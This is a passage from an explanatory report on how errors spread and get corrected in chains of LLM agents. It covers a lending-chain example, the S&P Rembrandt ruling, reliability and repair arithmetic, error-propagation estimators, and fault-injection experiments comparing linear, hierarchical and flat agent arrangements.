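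All three escape probabilities are shares of the full 346 errors, including those that an earlier check had flagged and an agent had since removed. This follows from the paper's other results: the check after the researcher flagged 75.4% of the errors, and all three checks together flagged 76.9%. If the 48.3% applied only to errors that had escaped the check after the researcher, the check after the analyst would have caught 51.7% of those, and the total would have been at least 88%.

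This affects the 89.3% figure most. Only about a quarter of the altered figures were still in the text after the writer finished, so even a perfect check would have had an "escape probability" of about 75%. The last column of the table instead divides the number of errors each check missed by the number still present. This calculation assumes that every flagged error was still in the text.

| Check after | Errors still present | Flagged, as a share of all 346 | Published escape probability | Missed, as a share of errors still present |
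|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 24.6% | 22% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 48.3% | 26% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 89.3% | 57% |

By this calculation, prose is still much harder to check than figures, but the miss rate barely rises between the researcher and the analyst. The recalculation also casts doubt on the paper's formula for longer chains. Singh and Pawar treat the four states as a Markov process, in which an error's next state depends only on its current one. They multiply the three escape probabilities to predict that 10.6% of errors will survive all the checks. The measured share was 16.2%, and they attribute the gap to rounding and format changes. But multiplying these probabilities is not valid, because they don't refer specifically to errors that escaped the previous check.

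The checks substantially reduced errors. Without them, 60.7% of the altered figures survived to the final report. A single check at the end left 58.4%, but it could do little to lower that figure because its rules let it only detect errors, not correct them. In 87 of 266 cases where an error was flagged, the next agent removed the wrong number without supplying the right one, leaving a gap in the report.

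### Why another experiment found that errors shrink

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic result in *Hallucination Cascade*. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. They split every answer into claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores for less support. The scores combined a comparison with reference facts and a language model's judgement. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, a ratio of 0.64. A ratio below one means that the chain reduced unsupported claims overall.

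The researchers also matched claims in each answer with claims in the next. Agents corrected 35.2% of them and weakened another 19.4%, moving them closer to the facts. They preserved 21.3% as hallucinations and amplified 7.3%. They deleted or "overcorrected" another 15.2%, for instance by distorting something true. This helps explain why factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, while the hallucination score improved. The hallucination score is an average over the claims in an answer, so an agent can lower it by cutting doubtful claims, even if it also cuts some true ones.

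Part of the improvement may come from the choice of models. The averages for each model match the averages for each position in the chain, so GPT-5.3 apparently always answered first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The score could have fallen simply because LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3. In a separate test of all six possible orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 or 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when the same model answered first. So later agents do seem to improve on earlier answers, by a little over half as much as the main result suggests.

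The two experiments conflict less than their titles imply, because they gave later agents very different chances to correct a mistake. Jamshidi and colleagues showed each agent the original question and all the earlier answers, and asked about subjects that language models learn about in training. An agent that reads a false statement about photosynthesis can use its training to reject it. Singh and Pawar's later agents saw neither the filing nor the researcher's original output, and few models could supply a company's exact costs from memory.

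The errors also differed. *Hallucination Cascade* mainly tracked unsupported claims that the models had produced themselves, and another model may well find these easy to doubt. *The Hallucination Snowball* used realistic numbers that a program had altered. Jamshidi and colleagues also asked successive agents to improve the same answer, so a claim kept roughly the same form, whereas Singh and Pawar's agents converted figures into ratios and prose. An average score for a whole answer can improve even if one serious error survives, so tracking each planted number is a stricter test. Planting errors in the chains of *Hallucination Cascade* would allow the closest comparison. Jamshidi and colleagues included such runs in their design but published no separate results for them.

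*The Hallucination Snowball* applies better to the lending chain. The applicant's income appears only in the applicant's documents, which the later agents don't see, and they can't tell from general knowledge that $105,000 is wrong.

### A credit rating that relied on the seller's figure

People also lose track of where a figure came from. Mondaq's *Rating agencies on notice after court finds S&P liable for investor losses* describes how the Dutch bank ABN Amro created a complex, highly leveraged investment in 2006 and marketed it as "Rembrandt" notes. Standard & Poor's (S&P), which grades investments by how likely they are to repay, gave the notes its highest rating, AAA. The firm Local Government Financial Services (LGFS) bought them from the bank and sold them to 13 local councils in New South Wales. Greenacre and O'Connor report in *Federal Court Awards Damages in Decision Against Credit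 Rating Agency* that the notes fell to less than 10% of their purchase value when the global financial crisis began.

The notes were constant proportion debt obligations. They earned income by insuring investors against defaults by large companies, and after a loss they sold more insurance to win the money back. Whether that could work depended heavily on volatility, which is how far the price of such insurance tends to move. Losses are usually small enough to recover when volatility is low, but when it is high, a run of losses can use up the noteholders' money before prices turn. A rating model that assumes too little volatility will therefore make the notes look safer than they are.

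The Australian courts examined S&P's use of a volatility figure that ABN Amro had supplied. The bank had built the product and stood to gain from a high rating, which was a reason to check the figure. S&P used the volatility and other assumptions to estimate risk, then converted the estimate into a rating of AAA, which LGFS passed on to the councils. The rating doesn't show who chose each assumption or how much a different assumption would change the result. S&P was still better placed than the reviewer agent in Singh and Pawar's chain, because a rating agency can estimate volatility itself from past market prices.

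In November 2012, Justice Jayne Jagot of the Federal Court ruled against all three firms. Mondo Visione's *Federal Court of Australia issues landmark judgment against S&P and ABN Amro* reported that the court found that the rating was misleading and deceptive and involved negligent misrepresentation. S&P had given investors its opinion that the notes could meet their financial obligations. According to Mondaq's account of the ruling, a rating agency could owe investors a duty of care if it had no reasonable basis for a rating or used a seriously flawed method.

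In the part of the judgment reproduced by North Coast Voices' *In which Standard & Poors, ABN Amro and Local Government Financial Services* (2012), Jagot did not accept that the financial crisis was the "real, essential or effective cause" of the councils' losses.

Three appeal judges largely upheld the decision in June 2014. The Federal Court of Australia's summary describes the original ruling as probably the first against a rating agency for misleading conduct and negligence. It also lists "mere conduit", meaning someone who only passes on another party's statement, among the issues on appeal. Mondaq's *Full Federal Court upholds landmark judgment* explains that firms that sell, arrange or rate such products may be liable to investors they have no direct relationship with. The councils lost around 25 million Australian dollars, according to InvestorDaily's *Federal Court rejects S&P appeal*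 (2014), and the three firms were liable for all of the damages. One of the three was LGFS, which had neither designed nor rated the notes.

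## Calculating how an error grows or fades along a chain

Singh and Pawar's planted figures mostly survived four agents, while unsupported claims became rarer from one agent to the next in the experiment by Jamshidi and colleagues. Fairly simple arithmetic shows how chains can behave so differently. The outcome depends on how often each step goes wrong, how often a later step corrects the error, how strongly each component reacts to a wrong input, and how many routes lead to the final output.

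### Multiplying the reliability of each step

The earlier calculation for spreadsheet cells also applies to the steps of a chain. If each step is right with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* steps are right is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. For 20 steps that are each right 98% of the time, that chance is 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or 67%.

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that mistakes at different steps are independent, that nothing corrects a mistake, and that every step is essential. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make the same assumptions and solve the formula for the number of steps. The chance of a flawless run falls to *s* after ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. That chance drops below one half at 35 steps if each step is 98% reliable, at 69 steps if each is 99% reliable, and at 693 steps if each is 99.9% reliable. Halving the error rate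 roughly doubles the number of steps a chain can have at the same success rate.

Multiplying the steps' reliabilities assumes that the steps fail independently. Suppose instead that 2% of loan forms are too faint to read, and every step fails on those forms and no others. The whole chain is then 98% reliable, however long it is. If each of the 20 steps fails on a different 2% of forms, the chain fails on 40% of them. So if we know only that each step is 98% reliable, the chain could be right anywhere from 60% to 98% of the time. The 67% from multiplication is near the low end of that range.

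The evidence on whether agents' mistakes are independent is mixed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a small positive correlation between errors at different steps in one of four conditions, where the steps were parts of a reasoning chain with shared context. Sinha and colleagues found a stronger effect in a task that needs almost no skill. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but within 15 steps the chance of an error-free run had fallen below 50% for even the best model in the first group tested.

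To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes it contained, the less accurate the models were at step 100. Long records reduced accuracy even without mistakes, though very large models mostly overcame this. Earlier mistakes did not affect Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer, so the effect of such mistakes may be weaker in newer agents. The effect also doesn't change *p*<sup>*n*</sup>, because a run with one mistake already counts as a failure. It matters only if a later step might have corrected the mistake.

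In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) compared the multiplication formula with 23,392 runs by ten open models on coding, web research and document tasks, and concluded that success rates fall faster than it predicts. One model, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks. If long tasks have four times as many steps, the formula predicts that it would complete 0.758<sup>4</sup>, or 33.0%, of them. It completed 22.2%. Mistral Nemo completed 12.1% of medium tasks, compared with a predicted 28.6% if those tasks are twice as long as short ones.

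These two examples are not typical. Of the ten models, six did worse than the same calculation predicted on medium tasks, but eight did better than predicted on long ones. The multiples of two and four are also rough guesses, because the researchers sorted tasks by how long they take people. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight actions from an agent.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) fitted three kinds of curve to results from nine mostly older models on artificial tasks. Multiplying by the same reliability at every step fitted best in 28 of 36 cases. But within long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, which contradicts the assumption of constant reliability. In a task that required following a hidden trail of links, Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with four links, but succeeded 87% of the time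 with eight and only 13% with sixteen. Extrapolating from eight links at constant reliability would give 76% at sixteen. The formula gives a reasonable first estimate for an untested chain, but is a poor substitute for testing the chain at full length.

### Allowing for repair

Let *q* be the chance that the work is currently wrong, *e* the chance that a step introduces an error into correct work, and *r* the chance that it repairs wrong work. After the next step, the chance that the work is wrong is

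*q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*e*

The first term covers work that was wrong and stayed wrong, and the second covers work that became wrong at this step. If *e* is 0.02, *r* is 0.10 and the chain starts with correct work, *q* is 2% after one step. After two steps it is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.02, or about 3.8%.

| Steps | Wrong, no repair | Wrong, 10% chance of repair per step | Wrong, 30% chance of repair per step |
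|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 12% | 6% |
| 20 | 33% | 15% | 6% |
| 50 | 64% | 17% | 6% |
| 100 | 87% | 17% | 6% |

With repair, *q* levels off at *e*/(*e* + *r*), which is 0.02/0.12, or about 17%, in the middle case. At that level, each step repairs as much wrong work as it creates. Each step multiplies the gap between *q* and this level by 1 − *e* − *r*, here 0.88. Even a modest chance of repair therefore changes the long-run result from near-certain failure to a fixed error rate.

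By the same formula, an extra agent lowers the error rate only if the share of wrong work reaching it is above *e*/(*e* + *r*). An agent with *e* = 0.02 and *r* = 0.10 reduces an error rate of 30% to 28%, but it raises an error rate of 5% to 6.4% because it then has far more correct work to spoil than wrong work to fix.

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived and tested this recursion for a model that repeatedly revises its own answer. They write it in terms of accuracy, using the chance that the model keeps a correct answer (1 − *e*) and the chance that it corrects a wrong one (*r*). They estimated both from a single round of revision, and the resulting predictions closely followed the measured accuracy over five rounds. When they set Llama3-8B's initial accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, its accuracy converged to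 the same final value each time. Asking that model "Are you sure?" made it abandon correct answers, which raises *e*, and its accuracy fell with each round.

In those experiments one model answered the same question every time, so it makes sense that *e* and *r* stayed nearly constant. They probably vary more in a chain of different agents. For instance, the errors that Singh and Pawar planted became harder to catch as they moved down the chain. If *r* drops from 0.10 to zero after the first ten steps, *q* reaches 28% after 20 steps instead of 15%.

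Repair may also be harder just after a mistake. Wang and colleagues cite results for the coding agent SWE-agent, whose edits with GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Part of this gap may exist because difficult tasks produce more failed edits.

Some errors become impossible to repair, as when the applicant in the lending chain signs the offer. Wang and colleagues add this possibility in an illustration with made-up rates. At each step, correct work has a 3% chance of going wrong, and wrong work has a 5% chance of causing an irreversible failure. With no repair, about 10% of runs avoid such a failure for 100 steps. With a 25% chance of repair at each step, about 60% do. Quick repair fixes the work and leaves less time for the error to do permanent damage.

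### Small errors, large errors and thresholds

So far, this report has treated work as either right or wrong. When the output is a number, the size of the error matters too. A component's sensitivity is the change in its output for each unit of change in its input. For a small error, multiplying the sensitivities along the chain gives approximately the factor by which the error grows or shrinks.

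The applicant from the lending chain earned $10,500 and pays $350 a month on existing debts. When debt payments rise from 4% to 40% of income, the estimated chance of default rises from 2% to 15%. Suppose it rises evenly, by 0.36 percentage points for each additional 1% of income that goes to debt payments. Now suppose the document agent records the applicant's income as $10,600 instead of $10,500.

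| Step | Sensitivity near the true income | Correct output | Output with $100 too much income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $0.083 more for each extra dollar a year | $875 | $883 |
| Debt share | 0.046 points lower for each extra dollar a month | 40% | 39.6% |
| Chance of default | 0.36 points lower for each point less of debt share | 15% | 14.9% |

The product of the three sensitivities is about −0.0014 points of default risk per dollar of annual income. A $100 error therefore lowers the estimate by 0.14 points, which matches the full calculation.

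The method fails for the original mistake, in which the agent recorded $105,000. Multiplying the extra $94,500 by the same sensitivity lowers the estimated chance of default by 130 points, to minus 115%, while the full calculation gives 2%. The debt share drops steeply when a low income rises a little, but it can't fall below zero, so each further dollar has less effect. A sensitivity measured with small errors is therefore unreliable for large ones.

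The terms agent can cancel the effect of an error, because it refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 10%. An applicant with these debts reaches that threshold at a recorded income of about $16,059. If the document agent overstates our applicant's income by $5,000, the recorded income is $15,500 and the estimate is still 10.3%, so the terms agent refuses the applicant, as it would have without the error.

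Another applicant has the same debts and a true income of $16,000. The correct estimate is 10.03%, so the bank should refuse. If the document agent records $16,100, an error of less than 1%, the estimate drops to 9.98% and the bank offers up to $48,300 instead of refusing.

The number of wrong decisions therefore depends on how accurately the document agent reads and how many applicants are close to the threshold. If its errors never exceed $100, they can change the outcome only for applicants within $100 of $16,059. Agents also have thresholds, but there is no formula for calculating them. In a near-tie like the one Shi and colleagues describe, a slightly different input could change the agent's search query.

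### Branches that rejoin

A component's gain is the fraction of an input error that appears in its output. If a component with a gain of 0.7 feeds one with a gain of 0.6, the pair passes on 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42, of the original error. Many chains, however, split and rejoin. If two branches each contain such a pair, receive the same error, and send their results to a component that adds them, the combined output contains 0.84 of the original error, twice as much as a single pair passes on.

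The general rule is to multiply the gains along each path and add the results for all the paths. Each of these split-and-rejoin stages doubles the number of paths, so three in a row create eight, each with a gain of 0.42<sup>3</sup>, or 0.074. Together the eight paths pass on 0.59 of the error, compared with 0.074 for three unbranched stages.

The total also depends on how the last component combines the branches. If it averages the two results, the total returns to 0.42. If it subtracts one from the other, equal errors cancel.

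In the lending chain, the monthly income reaches the terms agent both directly and through the credit model. The effects of an error on these two paths multiply instead of adding, because the path through the credit model determines whether the bank lends and the direct path determines how much. If only the credit model receives the misread income, it estimates a 2% chance of default, and the terms agent offers 36 times the true monthly income, or $31,500. If only the direct path carries the error, the credit model estimates a 15% chance of default and the bank refuses the loan. These separate effects add up to $31,500, but when both paths carry the error, the offer is $315,000.

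### Measuring how agents respond

Researchers can estimate an agent's gain by giving the agent slightly different inputs and comparing the outputs, since there is no formula for it. Yu and colleagues do this with a method called Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA).

The method runs the same question twice, once normally and once with a planted error. Another language model then scores how much each agent's input and output changed between the runs, giving four scores from 0 to 1 for factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to the sources and irrelevance to the task. Each agent call then gets two matrices, or tables of numbers. The first, *A*, describes how the planted error and any changes in upstream messages combine to change the agent's input. The second, *M*, describes how a change in the input affects the output. For instance, one number in *M* might measure how strongly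 factual changes in the input are associated with hallucination in the output.

For a path that starts at agent 0 and ends at agent *k*, the predicted effect on the output is

*M*<sub>*k*</sub>*A*<sub>*k*</sub> ⋯ *M*<sub>1</sub>*A*<sub>1</sub>*M*<sub>0</sub>*Bz*

Here *z* contains the scores for the original error, and *B* describes how that error enters agent 0's input. The matrices apply from right to left, so the error enters, passes through agent 0, crosses to agent 1, and so on. The calculation multiplies gains as before, but uses matrices instead of single numbers.

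The prediction for the whole system, *ŷ*, adds up all the paths:

*ŷ* = *C*(*I* + *W* + *W*<sup>2</sup> + … + *W*<sup>*L*</sup>)*MBz*

In this equation, *B* and *M* cover all the agents. *W* carries a change across one arrow of the dependency graph and through the agent that receives it, so *W*<sup>2</sup> covers every route with two arrows. *L* is the number of arrows in the longest path, and *C* selects the final output. *I* leaves a change as it is, which accounts for outputs that need no further handoff. With only one kind of error and handoffs that change nothing, the equation gives 0.42 and 0.84, as in the examples above.

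Yu and colleagues fitted the matrices on one set of questions and tested the predictions on another. The questions came from HotpotQA, which requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the agents ran on three Qwen models in six arrangements. For comparison, the researchers fitted simpler estimators that predict the final output directly from the original error. The best of these, the direct-matrix estimator, uses a single matrix. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured responses, where 1 means the method puts the conditions in exactly the right order. The average error of the predicted scores is in brackets.

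| Estimator | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number for all errors | 0.25 (0.29) | 0.04 (0.27) | 0.27 (0.27) |
| Direct matrix | 0.58 (0.26) | 0.46 (0.25) | 0.36 (0.25) |
| REPA | 0.84 (0.24) | 0.85 (0.23) | 0.83 (0.22) |

REPA is much better at predicting which conditions let more of an error through, but hardly better at predicting how much. An average prediction error of 0.22 to 0.24 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. In a wider test on ten subjects, the rank correlation for questions about photosynthesis was 0.82, but the average prediction error was 0.39. For questions about DNA, the figures were 0.93 and 0.02. A developer could use REPA to decide which of several designs to test first, but not to set a limit on the size of the final error.

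Part of REPA's advantage probably comes from using information about where the error entered. The direct-matrix estimator uses one matrix for all the entry points in an arrangement, so it can't distinguish an error in the first agent's input from the same error in the last agent's. A separate direct matrix for each entry point would be a fairer comparison. The scoring may also have helped REPA, because the language model that compared the two runs received information about the planted error and an instruction to ignore it.

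REPA predicts changes in content, not the chance of a wrong answer. If the normal run gives the wrong birthplace and the run with the planted error gives a different wrong one, the content has changed but the answer is no worse. REPA also does not cover mistakes that agents make on their own (*e* in the recursion), because it predicts no change when the planted error is zero. Its matrices contain no negative numbers, so in its predictions errors on two branches can add up but never cancel, even if one agent's job is to compare the branches and remove discrepancies.

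### Estimating the chance that an agent is wrong

*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) presents IE-Prop, a method that predicts the chance of error directly and allows for both propagation and correction. For each message, IE-Prop estimates two effects on the receiver's risk of error, one if the sender was right and one if the sender was wrong. It then weights them by the estimated chance that the sender was wrong. The recursion does much the same with *e* and 1 − *r*, but IE-Prop estimates new values for every exchange.

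The calculation adds the effects on a log-odds scale, which keeps the result between 0% and 100%. Suppose the receiver's own output suggests a 10% risk of error, or log-odds of −2.2. The exchange lowers the log-odds by 0.5 if the sender was right and raises them by 2 if the sender was wrong. When the sender has a 20% chance of being wrong, the weighted effect is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 2 = 0, so the risk stays at 10%. When the sender has a 60% chance of being wrong, the weighted effect is +1 and the risk rises to 23%.

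Ganguly and colleagues tested IE-Prop on four-agent systems running on small Qwen3 models. They scored how well it ranked wrong final answers as riskier than correct ones, with 0.5 equal to guessing. It scored between 0.68 and 0.89 on school mathematics problems with the largest model, but between 0.49 and 0.53 on medical questions with the smallest, about the same as guessing. In simple chains, tracking risk through several agents raised the score by about 0.03 compared with using only the previous agent's own risk.

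Allowing for correction did not always improve the estimates. An earlier method, PropUQ-MAS, assumes that a riskier sender can never make the receiver safer, and it did better than IE-Prop in some tests, including two of the three mathematics tests on simple chains with the largest model. IE-Prop also requires the receiver's output to estimate the risk, so it can help an operator choose which finished answers to check, but it can't predict how a new chain will behave before it runs.

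## How the arrangement of agents changes the spread of an error

A developer with five agents can put them in a line, put one in charge of the others, or let each agent read everything the others write. This choice affects how many agents receive a wrong claim, how often they receive it, and whether any of them can check it. Experiments comparing arrangements appear to give conflicting results about which is safest, partly because researchers use the same names for different designs.

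### One wrong claim in five arrangements

In the lending chain described earlier, an income of $10,500 was misread as $105,000, and the same file contained a pay slip for $875 a month.

When agents are arranged in a line, each one receives the claim once, from the agent before it. A later agent can contradict the claim only if it has the pay slip or another source, and agents near the end usually have the fewest sources. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares types of failure in 851 recorded runs of multi-agent systems. In layered pipelines, where work only moves forward, agents withheld information or ignored what they received more often than they would if the arrangement made no difference.

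A coordinator divides the job among specialists. One reads the income, another lists the debts, and a third values the house. The coordinator sees all their reports, so it might notice that someone with an income of $105,000 has bank deposits of only $875 a month, but only if one of the specialists happened to look at the deposits. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that adding more specialists supplies no redundancy, because they work on different subtasks. The coordinator can also spread the error by sending the $105,000 figure to every specialist as background. Several reports then repeat the figure, which looks like agreement.

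Independent workers do the same job without communicating, and a final step merges their answers. Suppose three workers read the form, and each has a separate 2% chance of misreading it. If the final step takes a majority vote, the result is wrong only if at least two workers misread the form, which has about a 0.12% chance of happening. If the final step pastes the three answers together and one wrong figure spoils the report, the chance is 5.9%. Averaging is no safer, because a single misreading changes the result. The average of $105,000, $10,500 and $10,500 is $42,000, which would qualify this applicant for a loan of up to $126,000. Voting works this well only if the workers make mistakes independently, and three copies of one model may well misread a faint decimal point in the same way.

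In a debate, agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, sometimes with a judge deciding at the end. The agent that misread the form sees that two others read $10,500, and may correct itself. However, the other two also see the wrong figure in every round, and one of them may adopt it. Debate does not consistently do better than simple voting, according to *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026).

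In a full mesh, every agent sees every other agent's output. Five agents in a line have four handoffs in total, while five in a full mesh read 20 messages in each round. Any agent with the pay slip can correct the claim for the whole group at once, but the claim also spreads that quickly. As soon as a second agent adopts it, the others receive it from two sources. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes how repeated exposure makes an agent more likely to adopt an error.

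The arrangement also includes how the agents reach a final decision. In *Corrupting Ties* (2026), fully connected agents decide by majority vote, while in lines and stars (a central agent surrounded by others) one designated agent decides, and the others cannot outvote it if it is wrong.

### What "17.2 times" measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated agents 4.4 times. These are the most widely quoted figures on this subject. The 17.2 figure does not mean that a team of independent agents fails 17.2 times as often as a single agent.

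The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. The teams were independent workers, a coordinator with three workers, three agents in a debate, and a hybrid in which workers under a coordinator could also talk to one another. All five arrangements had the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget. The researchers planted no errors and mainly measured how often each arrangement completed its task.

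The paper's 2026 revision defines two amplification factors. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and the paper puts it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors. They are estimates, based on the text of each run's records, of the extra computation caused by coordination failures, with a single agent set at 1.

| Arrangement | Average success rate | Failure rate divided by single agent's | Trace-level factor |
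|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent workers | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The third column is calculated from the average success rates, and its values are slightly below the paper's own range. A factor of 17.2 can't be a ratio of task failure rates, because single agents failed at 53.4% of tasks and 17.2 times that is 918%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) nevertheless quotes the two trace-level figures alongside a theorem about the ratio of failure probabilities. The theorem says that the ratio for independent agents can't exceed the number of agents, which was three in these teams.

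It is less clear what the trace-level factor measures. The paper defines it as reflecting coordination failures, yet it is highest, at 17.2, for the agents that never communicate. The paper reports no coordination failures in those agents' runs, which took only 58% more turns than a single agent's. Elsewhere it describes the 17.2 as the propagation of errors, and the section that reports the factor gives no formula. In the paper's statistical model, the factor had no significant effect of its own on success. A bank should therefore not use 17.2 as a multiplier.

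The result that independent workers have a modest disadvantage does not apply to independent workers who vote, because the final step in these teams pasted the workers' outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.

The type of task mattered far more than these averages indicate. On questions for financial analysts, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a team with a coordinator 63.1%. On PlanCraft, a set of crafting tasks from the video game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, a team with a coordinator 28.2%, and independent workers 17.0%. The financial questions split naturally into parts, such as company filings and regulatory news, that agents could research at the same time, but each step in PlanCraft depends on the one before. Coordinators still split the PlanCraft tasks, for instance by asking one agent to look up a recipe, a second to check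 an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. A single agent did the same job in three turns, while the teams used much of their budget on messages.

### Planting faults on purpose

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested arrangements more directly by making one agent in each team unreliable. In one method, a language model rewrote the agent's instructions so that it still did its job but introduced errors that were hard to spot. In the other, a program intercepted the agent's messages and, by default, put errors into a fifth of the lines or sentences. The other agents received no warning.

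The experiment covered six existing systems, two for each of three structures, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The tasks were writing code, solving trick arithmetic problems, translating, and judging which of two texts was better. Performance dropped by 23.7% in linear systems, 10.5% in flat systems, where agents talk with one another as equals, and 5.5% in hierarchical systems.

The gap between the hierarchical and flat systems may not be real. The paper's conclusion gives different figures for the hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods. These average 10.7%, about the same as for the flat systems. Also, both hierarchical systems handled all four tasks, while one of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones handled only code, the task that suffered most from errors. Depending on how the researchers averaged the results, this could have made the hierarchical systems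 look better. These problems are less likely to explain the linear systems' poor results.

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, planted a wider range of faults, with 15 kinds that include invented facts, lost memory, unworkable plans, contradictory instructions and messages that loop. They tested three systems running on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes code using agents that work in a fixed sequence of roles and share a record of messages. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, using a judge that checks each answer and sends faulty ones back for revision. Camel pairs two agents, one of which instructs the other, and was tested on shopping on a simulated website.

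The robustness score is the share of tasks a system still solves with a fault present, out of those it solves without one. The ranges in the table cover both models.

| Fault | MetaGPT (fixed sequence) | Table-Critic (loop with a judge) |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that cannot work | 44–56% | Over 89% |
| An agent with two conflicting roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague instructions | At most 14% | 17–41% |
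| An order to trust another agent completely | 0% | 6–71% |

The loop did better in every row. The paper's main claim is that closed loops neutralise over 40% of the faults that make linear workflows collapse. That figure seems to come from the 45-point gap in the first row, and is not a count of faults across all 15 kinds. In other tests, when a fault removed critical information from a message, MetaGPT's score stayed above 90% because later agents could find the information in the shared record, while Camel's fell to about 67%. MetaGPT also scored above 93% on duplicated, circular and misdirected messages, which ordinary software filters out before an agent reads them.

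Each system did a different job, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the arrangement from the effect of the task. A wrong plan may do more damage to a program than to an answer about a table. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also cautions that results from synthetic faults in three architectures don't show that closed loops are better in general.

### Why the studies disagree

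Central control did best in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, about as well as a single agent in the averages of Kim and colleagues, and worst in a more recent experiment. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interfered with messages between agents on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair. They made messages late, incomplete, outdated or wrong, or stopped them from arriving. Under these conditions, hierarchical teams succeeded 3.2% of the time, linear teams 3.3%, and flat teams 53.0%.

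Most of this conflict disappears when one looks at what whoever is in charge receives. In one of the hierarchical systems that Huang and colleagues tested, a judge sees two debaters' answers to the same question. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the supervisor delegates to a single worker and waits for its report. If that report is faulty, the supervisor is no better off than the last agent in a line. Their "flat" team is a line in which the worker also sends its evidence directly to the agent that makes the final decision. Studies also label individual systems inconsistently. Huang and colleagues class Camel as flat, while Jia and colleagues call it linear.

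The extra route helps only with faults that occur after it branches off. The flat team's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the line's when a message with the final evidence failed to arrive, but the difference was less than one point when the fault came earlier. A misread income would therefore reach the decision by both routes. Silent failures, in which the work carries on with no immediate sign of trouble, were almost as common in the flat team (16.6% of runs) as in the line (17.6%).

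The figures of about 3% probably exaggerate how often lines give wrong answers, since some tasks required the expected evidence to arrive as well as the right answer. One run gave the correct answer but counted as a failure because the verifier had accepted a message with three required fields missing.

A coordinator also has to use what it receives. The fault in the last row of the table tests this by keeping Table-Critic's arrangement intact while the judge is told to accept every answer without checking. With GPT-5 in all the roles, the robustness score was 79% when an agent had conflicting roles and 6% when the judge was told not to check. With the judge only forwarding answers, the loop protected the system little better than a line.

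Huang and colleagues kept the handoffs in a linear team of three coding agents the same but added an instruction that each agent should challenge the work it received. Without any faults, the original team solved 76.2% of problems. A faulty coder reduced this to 43.3% or 40.9%, depending on how the fault was introduced, but with the added instruction the team still solved 70.7% or 72.0%. The instruction alone recovered more than 80% of the loss. Adding an inspector to review every message brought the scores to 75.0% and 73.8%. Much of the linear team's weakness in this experiment therefore came from agents that did not question their input, which a developer can change without rearranging the team.

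The choice of task explains some of the remaining differences. In the same study, faulty agents reduced performance by 22.6% in coding but only 4.7% in translation, where one awkward phrase rarely ruins the result. Studies that use mostly coding tasks will therefore make every arrangement look more fragile. Some systems even improved when they received planted errors, because an obvious mistake could prompt agents to recheck the code and find an older mistake nearby.

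The effect of an error also depends on which agent is faulty. In the main experiment by Huang and colleagues, the faulty agent was always one that did the work, such as a coder or a debater, and never the judge. The favourable result for hierarchical systems therefore assumes a reliable agent at the top. When the researchers made the instructing agent faulty instead, scores were lower in both systems they tested. Camel scored 25.3 on coding, compared with 29.3 when the fault was in the agent that followed instructions. MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder. These differences are small and come from only two systems.

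The timing of an error can matter even more than an agent's rank. On website administration tasks, linear teams running on DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded 72.2% of the time after losing a result from the website, because the worker could often look it up again. The teams never succeeded when the worker's final report was lost, because no agent went back to the website at that stage.

### What a stronger model changes

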